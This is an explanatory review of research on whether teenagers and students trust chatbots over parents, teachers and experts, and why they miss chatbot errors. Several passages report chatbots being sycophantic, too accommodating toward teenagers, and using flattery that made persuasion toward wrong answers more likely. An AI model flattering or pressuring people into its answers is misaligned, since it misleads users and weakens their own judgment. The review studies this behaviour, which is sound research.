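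The age differences are tentative. Only 15 high-school students took part, and they attended a six-week online programme, while the middle-school students came to a two-day camp. The researchers compared chatbots rather than students, and the 24 middle-school students built 58 chatbots, so many of these students counted more than once. Students' preferences for how their own chatbots should talk also don't prove whose answers they would believe. A 15-year-old could set the slider to medium and still accept a confident answer from somebody else's chatbot.

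### Dating advice from parents and language models

The largest experiment to test AI advice against parents' advice on adolescents was about relationships. *An Experimental and Qualitative Comparison of the Quality of Dating Advice* reports on 404 teenagers aged 13 to 17. The researchers preregistered the experiment by publicly filing their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

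Each teenager read three realistic dating conflicts from a popular relationship-advice app, along with advice on how to respond. The advice came from either a parent or a language model, chosen at random. The models were ChatGPT, Gemini and AskElle, which had extra training in relationship advice. Adaptivity's *Adolescence, AI, and the Future of Authentic Human Connection* describes AskElle as an app for young people created by Elle Liemandt. Participants then rated how much the advice would help with coping, how likely they would be to act on it and how trustworthy it was.

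Across these measures, the models' advice scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the parents'. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen piece of AI advice would outscore a randomly chosen piece of parental advice about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were equally good. The researchers put the probability that the models had an advantage at over 99%, but the advantage was modest, and much of the parental advice must have scored higher than much of the AI's.

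This finding concerns how good the advice seemed, and it can't show that teenagers defer to AI. It is unclear from the published abstract whether participants knew who had written each answer. If they didn't know, they couldn't have preferred an answer because it came from a chatbot. If they did know, the wording and the author's name changed together, so their effects can't be told apart from the ratings. To test the effect of the name alone, the researchers would have had to show some teenagers a parent's text with an AI's name on it, or the reverse.

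The experiment also did not compare a chatbot with the teenager's own parent. Participants read about other people's problems, and the parents who wrote the advice were presumably strangers to them. A mother who has met her daughter's boyfriend and watched the last break-up knows things that neither a stranger nor ChatGPT could include in an answer. She also has to live with her daughter afterwards, which may make her advice more careful or more irritating.

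The researchers' analysis of the wording suggests that parents did worse because they tended to play down the teenagers' feelings and treat their problems as temporary and superficial. A parent may well be right that a quarrel at 15 will soon pass, but hearing this is little comfort at the time. The general-purpose chatbots, by contrast, were too accommodating, sometimes encouraged extreme readings of the situation, and might have left young people brooding. The most successful advice acknowledged the teenager's feelings, questioned their interpretation, and offered clear steps with examples of what to say.

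Teenagers rated the models higher overall, even though the researchers thought some of the chatbots' answers might do harm. High ratings are therefore a poor measure of how good the advice was. Dating advice has no agreed right answers, so the ratings also don't measure how well teenagers tell good advice from bad.

Participants' preferences also changed as they read more. Averaged over the three scenarios, AskElle did no better than ChatGPT or Gemini. Teenagers preferred the general-purpose models when the models' advice came first, but strongly preferred AskElle when its advice came third. Once they could directly compare advice from parents, general-purpose models and AskElle, they overwhelmingly chose AskElle. A chatbot's answer can seem impressive until the reader has something to compare it with, which is a reason to be cautious about experiments that collect only one rating.

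### Adding the author's name

A Norwegian experiment separated the effect of an answer's wording from the effect of knowing who wrote it. Brandtzaeg and Skjuve (2026), in *AI aversion?*, took 36 mental health questions that young people had sent to ung.no, a government-funded advice service, along with the replies from its health professionals, and had ChatGPT answer the same questions. Then 440 Norwegians aged 17 to 21 each read two of the questions with both replies. Of these, 224 knew only that the answers came from an online help service, and the researchers had removed giveaways such as "As an AI". The other 216 saw which answers came from ChatGPT and which came from a health professional.

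Among participants who didn't know who wrote each answer, 39% recommended ChatGPT's answers, 27% the professionals' and 34% both. Among those who knew, the figures were 24%, 46% and 31%. Both groups judged the same answers, so the reversal must come mostly from knowing who wrote them.

Seeing the names changed the ratings less than it changed which answer people would recommend. Participants who didn't see the names rated ChatGPT higher for making the person feel heard, relevance, clarity and usefulness, though all the averages were above 5 out of 7. Participants who saw them rated the professionals higher for making the person feel heard, with no statistically significant difference on the other measures. Of those who saw the names, 24% said one reason they liked an answer was that a health professional had written it.

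This is close to deference to the professionals. It need not reflect prejudice against AI, since a reader who can't check advice about anxiety has good reason to care whether its author is trained and accountable. Some researchers call the pattern *AI aversion*, a reluctance to accept what an AI produces even when it is as good as a person's work. Others call it *human favouritism*, because people in their experiments thought better of a text when they knew a person was involved, but not worse of it when they knew an AI was. The Norwegian results fit either description.

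Most of these participants were adults, and the questions excluded suicide, eating disorders and sexual abuse. Brandtzaeg and Skjuve describe an earlier study by Young and colleagues in which young people's preferences depended on the topic. They preferred adult mentors' replies overall, and especially on suicidal thoughts, but preferred AI replies on less emotionally charged topics. ChatGPT generated its answers for the Norwegian experiment in May 2023, and participants read them in June 2024. Young people have had more than two years since then to get used to chatbots, and the chatbots have improved.

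Labels can have mixed effects even when no human adviser is involved. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues ran a field experiment with 60 students at a high school in Henan, China. One group saw AI-produced news and comments with no label, another saw them with a simple AI label, and a third saw them with a detailed one. The simple label raised students' trust in AI bots but lowered their trust in news and their willingness to share it. The detailed label slightly reduced trust in conversations and sharply reduced sharing of news. With about 20 students in each group, the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere, but the results are a reason not to assume that the word "AI" always makes teenagers more trusting or always makes them less so.

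### Wrong advice from an older adult

Adolescents sometimes follow an adult's advice even when the evidence contradicts it. In *Consider the Source* (Lourenco, Decker and colleagues, 2015), 20 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and 25 adults aged 18 to 30 played a game in which they chose repeatedly between pairs of coloured treasure chests and learned by trial and error which chest in each pair paid out more often. For one pair, a supposed earlier player of about their own age recommended a chest. For another, an older adult who looked about 43 did. Both recommended the worse chest, which paid out 30% of the time, compared with 70% for the other.

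After 240 choices with feedback, everyone had had plenty of chances to learn that the advice was bad. The researchers then presented the chests in new combinations without revealing the results. The peer's advice had no measurable influence, but the older adult's still shifted choices by about 8 percentage points towards the recommended chest. Adolescents and adults were equally susceptible. The researchers had expected teenagers to be swayed more by their peers than by an older adult.

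The effect and the sample are both small. When participants chose directly between the adult's chest and the peer's, their preference for the adult's wasn't statistically clear. But unlike the dating study, this experiment had a right answer and included bad advice. It also recorded what teenagers chose instead of what they said they would do. In the animal-counting experiments in Pune, students also gave an adult's estimate slightly more weight than a peer's.

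Neither experiment included a machine, but Lourenco and colleagues mention an earlier study in which unattributed advice appeared on a screen. Adults in similar experiments follow such advice, but the children and adolescents in that study did not. This result may not apply to chatbots, which, unlike a line of anonymous text, explain their answers, respond to objections and have often been right before.

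### University students and the "expert" label

Whether advice is labeled as coming from a chatbot or an expert has sometimes made little difference to university students. In April 2023, 118 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects for *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023). All the advice came from GPT-3.5, which is now outdated, but some students read that it came from an "AI chatbot" and others from an "expert".

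Students estimated how likely each option was, saw the advice, and revised their estimates. A student who gave option B a 40% chance and moved to 60% after learning that the adviser had chosen B covered 20 of the 60 points between their first estimate and certainty, so their weight of advice was one third. Students gave about this much weight to the chatbot's answers when these came without an explanation. Zhang had predicted that students would give the chatbot more weight than the expert, but the estimated difference was under 3 percentage points and not statistically significant.

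Zhang's non-significant result doesn't rule out an effect of the label. The true weight for the expert's unexplained answers could plausibly have been anywhere from about 14 points lower than the chatbot's to 9 points higher. Jones and colleagues found that students followed AI advisers more than human ones.

Experience made a clearer difference in Zhang's experiment. Students saw the correct answer after each question, and those who had received more accurate advice so far gave the next piece more weight. The effect was somewhat stronger for the chatbot than for the expert. Preschoolers respond the same way to a robot that names things correctly, and in both cases the effect depends on someone revealing who was right. Students also relied more on advice in subjects where they felt uncomfortable. Overall, students in this laboratory experiment gave advice less than half the weight it deserved,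 and most could have scored better by deferring to the model more.

Feedback on coursework differs because the teacher has read the brief, knows the course and usually awards the mark. UTS Education Express' *GenAI vs teachers who do students trust for feedback* (2025), which summarises research by Henderson and colleagues, reports that university students doubted AI's reliability and its grasp of their context and discipline. AI could produce long descriptive comments, but teachers were better at identifying what needed to improve. The summary concludes that the two serve different needs. A student might therefore choose by task, asking a chatbot to tidy a paragraph and a lecturer whether the argument works. Similarly, the graduate students whom Pal and colleagues interviewed trusted human experts more but used AI more often.

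### Blind ratings, labels and disagreements

To find out whom the student with the physics homework would believe, a researcher could present the two answers about the car in several ways. The choice largely determines what the researcher can conclude from the results.

| Comparison | What students see | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Both answers, without the authors' names | Which answer seems better |
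| Labelled | The same answer, credited to a chatbot for some students and to a teacher for others | How far the name changes their opinion of it |
| Real disagreement | "Yes" from the chatbot and "no" from the teacher, and they must write down one | Whose answer they adopt |

A blind comparison can't detect deference because participants don't know whether the advice comes from a machine or a person. Labelling the source can show that it affects their opinion of the advice, but that opinion may not change what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had adults consider a charitable donation with a chatbot, with another person or alone. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Yet donations didn't differ between the groups, including the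 one that received no advice.

For 13- to 17-year-olds, the main evidence comparing AI advice with parents' advice is the dating experiment, which concerns the quality of the advice. Within that age range, only the 17-year-olds in Norway have taken part in labelled comparisons between AI and a human adviser. The Henan students saw AI labels but had no teacher or parent to choose instead. Researchers have staged disagreements between a machine and a person for preschoolers, and Lourenco and colleagues set an adult's advice against what adolescents had learned for themselves. No published experiment appears to have made adolescents choose between contradictory answers from a chatbot and from a teacher or parent.

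Such an experiment would also have to vary which source is right. If the chatbot's answer about the car were always correct, a student who chose it might be deferring to the chatbot or might understand acceleration.

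## Why students miss a chatbot's errors

When a chatbot contradicts a teacher, the student at least knows that one of them is wrong, but for most chatbot errors the student has no conflicting answer to compare. Students tend to miss these errors because they don't know the subject well enough, because wrong answers read as smoothly as right ones, and because nobody tells them afterwards which answers were wrong. Most of the experiments tested adults, many of them undergraduates. The main exceptions are an Estonian study of 18- and 19-year-olds in their last year of school and a French study of 13- to 15-year-olds.

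### Errors in an unfamiliar subject

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. Their 177 participants, college students and adult learners, could ask it anything while they worked through practice problems. They could also use an online textbook and search engines, and could earn a small bonus by reporting wrong answers with a button under each reply.

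Participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from Li's university. Those whose chatbot made errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. Some participants may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the practice scores suggest that most errors went unnoticed. The study was quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups could explain part of the gap in scores.

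Participants could have checked the chatbot's answers, but many only compared them with what they already knew and stopped there if they saw no conflict. This works badly for beginners, who may know nothing that contradicts a wrong answer. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did. Participants who trusted it less reported more of its errors. Practice scores fell most among women and among people who knew little statistics to begin with.

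*When LLMs Hallucinate* reports more hopeful results from maths tutoring. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback. Learners also made some progress even when all the feedback was wrong, apparently because they noticed the errors and spent longer thinking about them. Errors are probably harder to notice when a tutor makes them only occasionally.

The closest classroom evidence from teenagers is less hopeful. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* describes a study of 153 high-school students in Taiwan on a six-week programming course. Those who used ChatGPT for the last three weeks finished with lower achievement and less belief in their own abilities than those who didn't. The researchers blamed unclear explanations, errors and overreliance, but they didn't control the errors, so they couldn't measure how much each factor contributed.

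### Answers that sound right

Li attributes some of the misplaced trust to chatbots' eloquent, confident answers. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) add in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* that learners may be overloaded or more interested in short-term gains.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. Shaw and Nave tested it with puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

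In their first study, 359 adults solved seven such puzzles in a laboratory. The researchers let 238 of them consult a chatbot, which was secretly set to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious but wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% of the puzzles where it was set to be right and 31.5% of those where it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Their discernment, the gap between these two rates, was only 13 percentage points. They were also more confident in their answers than people without a chatbot (77% against 65%).

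The 79.8% probably overstates how often people deferred to the chatbot, because many would have reached the same wrong answer alone. Someone who already thinks the answer is "10 cents" and then reads "10 cents" in the chat is agreeing with the chatbot rather than deferring to it. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, because the researchers decided at random when the chatbot would be wrong. That 14-point drop is averaged over all the puzzles, including the many on which people never opened the chat.

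A friendly tone can make wrong answers more persuasive. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 adults six factual questions online, and a chatbot gave them wrong answers to three. Participants could check any answer elsewhere, but many still accepted wrong ones, and they accepted more wrong answers when the chatbot wrote warmly. Some participants always checked and others never did, and this depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on the particular answer.

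### Learning from a chatbot's record

People might still learn from experience which sources to doubt. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. In the first three experiments, they got about half right, no better than guessing.

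Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, true or false. On the first four questions, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many participants then adopted its answer.

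| Experiment | Participants | Feedback after each question | Adviser always right so far | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 undergraduates, mean age 21.6 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 undergraduates, mean age 21.3 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 420 undergraduates, mean age 21.3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Same group, different participants | No | 38% | – | 48% |
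| 4, AI adviser | 386 adults in the whole experiment, mean age 36.8 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Same group, different participants | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiments 1 and 2, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation gave less weight to an adviser with a bad record. Those who got no feedback followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row as readily as one that had been right four times.

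Because the researchers had run those two experiments at different times, in Experiment 3 they randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. They also made persuasion harder by choosing a fifth question that each participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and having the adviser always argue for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% gave in to the adviser that had been right so far and 21% to the one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

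Trust can be dangerous even when it is well earned. These participants had correctly learned that the adviser was reliable, and 67% of them then gave up a correct answer they were almost sure of on its advice.

Not all of this was strictly deference, because a participant may have found the argument convincing. On the fifth question of Experiment 3, 42% of participants who had a conversation adopted the suggested answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message naming it. So much of the effect came from the arguments, but participants were poor at telling good arguments from bad. Across the four experiments, people who were only 50% confident were about as easy to move towards a false answer as towards a true one. Among people who were 90% confident, true answers had an advantage of about 17 points. But confidence is an unreliable defence, since 45% of the answers that participants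 gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Some participants noticed the errors and followed the adviser anyway. In Experiment 2, participants judged that the adviser with the worst record had made more errors than the one with the best, yet they relied on both equally. In Experiment 1, participants who had seen the adviser fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still took its advice on the fifth question. People so unsure of their first answer might have switched about 40% of the time regardless of the adviser's record. Even so, participants' trust had fallen further than their reliance.

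Experiment 4 compared AI and human advisers, using adults recruited online rather than students. Over all five questions, participants ended up agreeing with the AI adviser 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65%. Both figures include questions on which participant and adviser agreed from the start. The human advisers were other participants, who knew no more about the subject and often had to defend an answer they didn't believe. A physics teacher would presumably argue better, so the comparison is weak evidence about chatbots and teachers. A good record helped the AI advisers but made no clear difference to the human ones.

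Jones and colleagues also analysed what advisers did in all 3,563 conversations. Flattery was the only tactic linked to successful persuasion in every analysis. When a model's opening message flattered the participant, the odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, even after the researchers adjusted for how the participant had opened the conversation. They didn't assign flattery at random, though, so something else could explain the link. GPT-5, the model in Experiment 4, was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

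Shaw and Nave found a similar benefit from combining feedback with payment. In their third study, of 450 adults online, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among other participants, and accepted slightly more of its correct ones. Their discernment was 34.5 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for the others. Because the same participants received both the money and the feedback, it isn't clear which helped more. Even with both, participants followed most of the wrong advice.

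The closest thing to this feedback at school is marked homework, but marks may arrive a week later, when the student has forgotten which answers came from the chatbot. Marks can also mislead students. If the teacher who thinks a car at constant speed can't be accelerating rejects the chatbot's correct "yes", the student learns to doubt the chatbot when it was right. Many health questions and personal problems never get a mark. Students can check answers themselves, but most of the teenagers in the Bradford study didn't do so regularly.

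### Reading about errors or practising

Another approach is to teach students about chatbot errors in advance. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short text on 36 Estonian students aged 18 and 19. Nineteen spent an average of about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only a brief introduction to ChatGPT. All 36 then saw eight maths puzzles meant for seventh- and eighth-graders, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer. Four of the answers were wrong.

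| Advice accepted | Brief introduction | AI-literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 81% | 63% |
| Wrong answers | 56% | 49% |
| Discernment | 25 points | 14 points |

Overall, the students adopted 52.1% of the wrong answers. Those who had read the longer text adopted fewer, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With so few students, the results are compatible with the text cutting acceptance of wrong answers by more than 25 points or raising it by 13. Those who had read the longer text also accepted fewer correct answers, and that difference was statistically significant. The text seems to have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT in general without making them better at spotting its errors. Students who took longer to decide also accepted fewer answers, both wrong and correct.

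Students who doubt a chatbot's answer also don't necessarily find the right one. The students rejected wrong advice 69 times, but then picked the right answer from the four remaining options only 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Teaching can also help people judge their own performance more accurately without protecting them from bad advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reanalyses a 2023 experiment by He and colleagues in which adults worked on logic problems with an AI's help. Among those who had misjudged their own performance, a tutorial reduced the average self-assessment error from 1.67 to 1.14. But it barely changed how many problems people got right when the AI's advice was wrong.

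Practice looks more promising. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 students aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. Of these, 76 attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail. They discussed flawed answers as a class. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a question would get a useful answer, tried it on a chatbot, judged the result and improved the question. Two days later, they and the 40 students who hadn't attended solved six science problems with a chatbot's help.

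Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out something important. For the car on the bend, an incomplete question might ask whether a car moving at a steady 40 km/h is accelerating, without mentioning the bend. A chatbot could reasonably answer no, giving the student a fluent but wrong answer to the homework.

Students from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete questions, while the other students accepted 66.7%. Both groups accepted the complete questions about equally often, so the workshop students weren't just more suspicious of everything. When they used an incomplete question, they followed it up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, but their final scores were only slightly higher (11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3). Students' answers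 to a questionnaire about AI, which included questions about trust, didn't predict their scores.

The workshop's benefits are uncertain, partly because Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes rather than individual students and had to leave out 27 students who attended but missed the test. Students practised noticing when an answer didn't fit the task, which is easier than noticing a false fact in an answer that does fit. The French workshop also lasted about 30 times as long as the Estonian reading and used younger students and different tasks. To find out whether practice itself makes the difference, researchers would have to compare the workshop with two hours of reading or lectures.

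### When errors become rarer

The experiments above are still relevant even though newer models make fewer mistakes. A current model would probably solve the puzzles that Puppart and Aru selected, which GPT-4o got wrong in 2024. But in most of these studies the researchers arranged the errors themselves, so the results show what people do when a chatbot is wrong, however often that happens.

No published study appears to measure how often current chatbots are wrong on the questions teenagers ask. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) provides one of the closest figures, finding errors in about 7% of AI-written feedback on statistics exams. The rate was about 3% when the student's answer was correct and 11% when it was wrong, so the feedback was more likely to mislead the students who most needed it.

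Fewer errors are still a clear gain. Suppose a student asks 500 questions a year. If the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and the student misses half of its errors, the student accepts 25 wrong answers. If the chatbot is wrong 1% of the time and the student misses every error, the student accepts only five. The better accuracy would make up for the student no longer catching any errors, unless the student had been catching more than 90% of them before.

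But the remaining errors become harder to learn from. A student who checks 20 answers has an 88% chance of finding at least one error if the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, but only an 18% chance if it is wrong 1% of the time. If each check takes five minutes, finding one error takes an average of 50 minutes at the 10% error rate and more than eight hours at the 1% rate. Most students would sensibly stop checking. They would then be in much the same position as the undergraduates in Experiment 3 whose adviser had always been right. Two-thirds of those undergraduates gave up a correct answer the first time the adviser was wrong.

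A low overall error rate can also hide weak spots. In the statistics exams, the AI's feedback contained no errors on 13 of the 38 tasks. A student who checked only those 13 would conclude that the feedback was always right. Similarly, a student who has never caught a chatbot making a mistake in physics may also trust its prediction of what will be on Friday's test, which only the teacher has seen.

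## Why students ask a chatbot when they trust people more

A student stuck on a physics problem at eleven at night can't ask the teacher until morning. Even then, the student has to admit, perhaps in front of the class, that they didn't follow the lesson. A chatbot answers at once, and nobody else needs to know. The student may therefore ask the chatbot even while believing that the teacher is more often right.

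In an invented example, a student values a right answer at 10 points and a wrong one at 0, and expects the teacher to be right 95% of the time and the chatbot 80%. The wait and embarrassment of asking the teacher subtract 3 points. Asking the teacher is then worth 9.5 − 3 = 6.5 points, and asking the chatbot is worth 8. The teacher would become the better choice only if the student expected the chatbot to be right less than 65% of the time.

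*Help-seeking threat* is education researchers' term for a student's worry that asking for help might harm their self-esteem. According to *Self-Reported AI Usage for Learning in Computer Science Education* (2026), students who need help but avoid asking for it may skip the question or write down any answer. Gray and Hobbs (2026), in *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support*, cite research on university students in which confident learners were more likely to seek help, but unconfident learners did better when they sought it. If embarrassment subtracts 10 points instead of 3 for an unconfident student, asking the teacher is worse than not asking, and without a chatbot the student would ask nobody.

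### Trusting the teaching assistant, asking the chatbot

Pal and colleagues interviewed eight computer science graduate students, aged 18 to 32, who described this trade-off in their own studies. In sessions of 60 to 75 minutes, the students compared pairs of short explanations of electrical engineering, one from a person and one from an AI, some of which contained deliberate mistakes. They saw the pairs first without labels, then with either accurate or swapped labels, and finally with the other type. They chose the explanation they preferred, rated their confidence and thought aloud.

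Students trusted teaching assistants and instructors for their experience, but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. One student praised the assistants' knowledge but said, "I don't want to bother them". Another called AI "terrible at math" but had no other option when stuck at 2 a.m. A third knew that AI made things up, but used it "way more than I probably should" because they could check its answers without anyone watching.

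The paired explanations tested which answers the students preferred. Pal and colleagues didn't count the students' questions to assistants or chatbots, so the evidence about whom they ask comes from self-reports. Eight volunteers are enough to show that some students trust one source and use another, but not how many do. Asking a teacher may also be different for teenagers, because a 14-year-old sees the teacher most days but often has to ask in front of classmates.

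A larger survey also suggests that trust isn't the main reason students use chatbots. *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots* (Pitts and Motamedi, 2026) asked 229 students about their views of chatbots and whether they intended to use them for learning. Students who found chatbots useful were the most likely to intend to use them, followed by those who enjoyed them. Trust had no statistically significant direct link with intention after accounting for the other factors. The link was indirect, because students who trusted chatbots more also tended to see them more favourably in other ways, such as finding them useful. So trust may still matter, but mainly through what students expect to get from a chatbot. The survey measured intentions rather than use.

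Students can also have relatively high trust in AI and still go to people first for help. Alpizar-Chacon, Keuning and colleagues (2025), in *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried*, surveyed 410 computing students in the Netherlands, including 86 school pupils aged 16 or over. Of the pupils, 40.7% trusted AI's output, compared with 16.8% of vocational college students and 19% of university students. Pupils were also more likely than university students to think that AI could guide them as effectively as a human teacher. Yet when they ranked their sources of help in computing classes, they put friends and classmates first, and their teacher mattered more to them than teachers did to the older students. Pupils who sit next to friends and see their teacher every week can easily get help from them, which may be why they didn't rank AI first despite their higher trust in it.

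### When a friend passes on the chatbot's answer

Asking another student also takes effort. For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, Hou, Man and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American universities between June and October 2024. One explained that before asking a person you have to read their tone and notice whether they are in a rush, whereas "with ChatGPT, you don't have to be polite". Another found a friend's help more comforting, but said that students no longer asked each other for help when ChatGPT could solve the problem.

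Thirteen of the 17 students described getting or giving help that came partly from AI. A student who admitted to struggling might be told, "Oh, just ChatGPT that instead". One student who never used AI still got its answers from her friends. This makes a friend less useful as a second opinion. If a student asks ChatGPT about the car and then asks a friend who has also asked ChatGPT, the two answers will probably agree, even when both are wrong.

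Using a chatbot can be embarrassing as well. Seven of the students brought up shame or stigma unprompted, including fears of seeming lazy or stupid. One described a seminar where students avoided AI, although the rules allowed it, because they didn't want to look like cheats, but would use it at home. So a chatbot spares students embarrassment mainly when they can use it in private.

### Personal questions

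Asking an adult is often riskier when the question is personal, since a parent may be hurt, tell someone else or punish the child. The charity Hopelab and the Center for Digital Thriving interviewed 30 people aged 14 to 22 in spring 2026 about using AI for support. In Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026), a teenage girl said she asked chatbots about her body because "It's just me and a chatbot". Others didn't want to burden friends who had troubles of their own. One young adult turned to ChatGPT about problems with a partner after the friend they had been talking to went through a break-up and couldn't bear to hear more.

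Some of these young people did trust chatbots not to use their secrets against them, and one believed that deleting the conversation was enough to keep it private. In the Knight Foundation's survey, 48% of high-school-age chatbot users felt freer to speak to chatbots than to people, and they may have trusted chatbots in the same way.

Hopelab's interviews explain the motives well but can't establish how common they are. In polls, relatively few teenagers say they use chatbots because talking to people is uncomfortable. Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* lists teenagers' reasons for using AI companions (chatbots that people talk to as they would to a friend) from a 2025 Common Sense Media survey. Entertainment (30%) and curiosity (28%) came well ahead of availability (17%), not being judged (14%) and finding it easier than talking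 to real people (9%). In Britain, the youth charity OnSide surveyed 5,035 people aged 11 to 18. Gizmodo's *An Alarming Number of Teens Say They Turn To AI For Company* reports that two in five turned to AI for advice, company or support, and that a fifth of those, or about 8% of everyone surveyed, found it easier than talking to a real person.

The figures reported from the 2025 Common Sense Media survey don't show whether teenagers confide in AI they distrust. WCCB Charlotte's *Teens say they are turning to AI for friendship* reports that half of the teenagers distrusted AI's advice, and that 33% had discussed serious matters with AI instead of with people. But all of the 33% could belong to the half who didn't express distrust. The researchers would have to report the two answers together to show how many teenagers fall into both groups.

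Feeling like a burden may matter more than having few friends. The 74's *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’* describes a March 2026 report by the Rithm Project, a US non-profit concerned with human connection. The report is based on a survey of 2,383 people aged 13 to 24. Kashyap Rajesh, a student who consulted on it, said that the number of friends and even loneliness barely predicted dependence on AI. Better predictors were feeling like a burden, feeling unable to be oneself and feeling that there was no one to turn to. A teenager with many friends may still feel that telling any of them about a problem would be a burden.

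### Which young people trust chatbots more

Two studies have looked for personal and family characteristics linked to adolescents' trust in AI or use of it. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 152 valid responses from 213 questionnaires distributed at three secondary schools in Shanghai. The students' average age was just under 16. *Emotional Intelligence and Adolescents' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Piombo, La Grutta and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 170 adolescents aged 13 to 17 and 175 parents in southern Italy. A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no straight-line relationship, and 1 or −1 means that they have a perfect one.

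| Study | Characteristic | What it went with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Resilience (coping with adversity) | Trust in chatbots | 0.18 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Knowledge of AI, self-rated | Trust in chatbots | 0.10, not significant |
| Qiu and colleagues | Social anxiety | Trust in chatbots | About 0, not significant |
| Piombo and colleagues | Emotional intelligence | Asking AI how to behave | −0.17 |
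| Piombo and colleagues | Emotional intelligence | Believing AI advises better than family | −0.14 |
| Piombo and colleagues | Authoritarian parenting (strict, with little discussion) | Asking AI how to behave | 0.34 |
| Piombo and colleagues | Parents' involvement in internet use | Asking AI how to behave | 0.27 |

Most of these links are weak. Resilience accounts for about 3% of the differences in trust among the Shanghai students, and authoritarian parenting for about 12% of the differences in how often people in the Italian study asked AI how to behave. Qiu and colleagues tested four characteristics against trust. If none of them were related to trust and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one statistically significant result would still be nearly one in five. The resilience finding therefore needs repeating before anyone relies heavily on it.

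Among Shanghai students older than about 16 and a half, the more socially anxious ones trusted chatbots less, while younger students showed no clear relationship. This counts against the idea that shy teenagers come to believe chatbots because they are afraid of people. But it doesn't rule out that they ask chatbots because asking a person is more uncomfortable, since they can do that without trusting the chatbot more. In follow-up interviews with 15 of the students, aged 16 to 19, some introverted participants found chatbots easier to talk to than people but kept those conversations superficial.

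The students in Shanghai mostly used chatbots for schoolwork, and some were ready to defer to them on it. One said that if they were unsure and chose option B but the chatbot answered D, they would "definitely believe it".

The margins of error in the Italian results on emotional intelligence are too narrow for 170 adolescents and fit a calculation that combined adolescents with parents. The parents used AI less. If they also scored higher on emotional intelligence, combining the two groups could produce a negative correlation between emotional intelligence and AI use even if the two were unrelated among the adolescents.

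A correlation wouldn't reveal the cause even in a perfect sample. A 15-year-old with a strict father may ask a chatbot about a party because he is afraid to ask his father. A father may also become stricter after discovering what his child has been discussing with a chatbot. Or a third factor, such as a divorce, could make the father harsher and leave the teenager with more questions and fewer people to ask. Each would produce the same correlation in a single questionnaire. If readers took the result for parental involvement as causal, they might wrongly conclude that parents should take less interest in what their children do online. Piombo and colleagues rule out causal conclusions.

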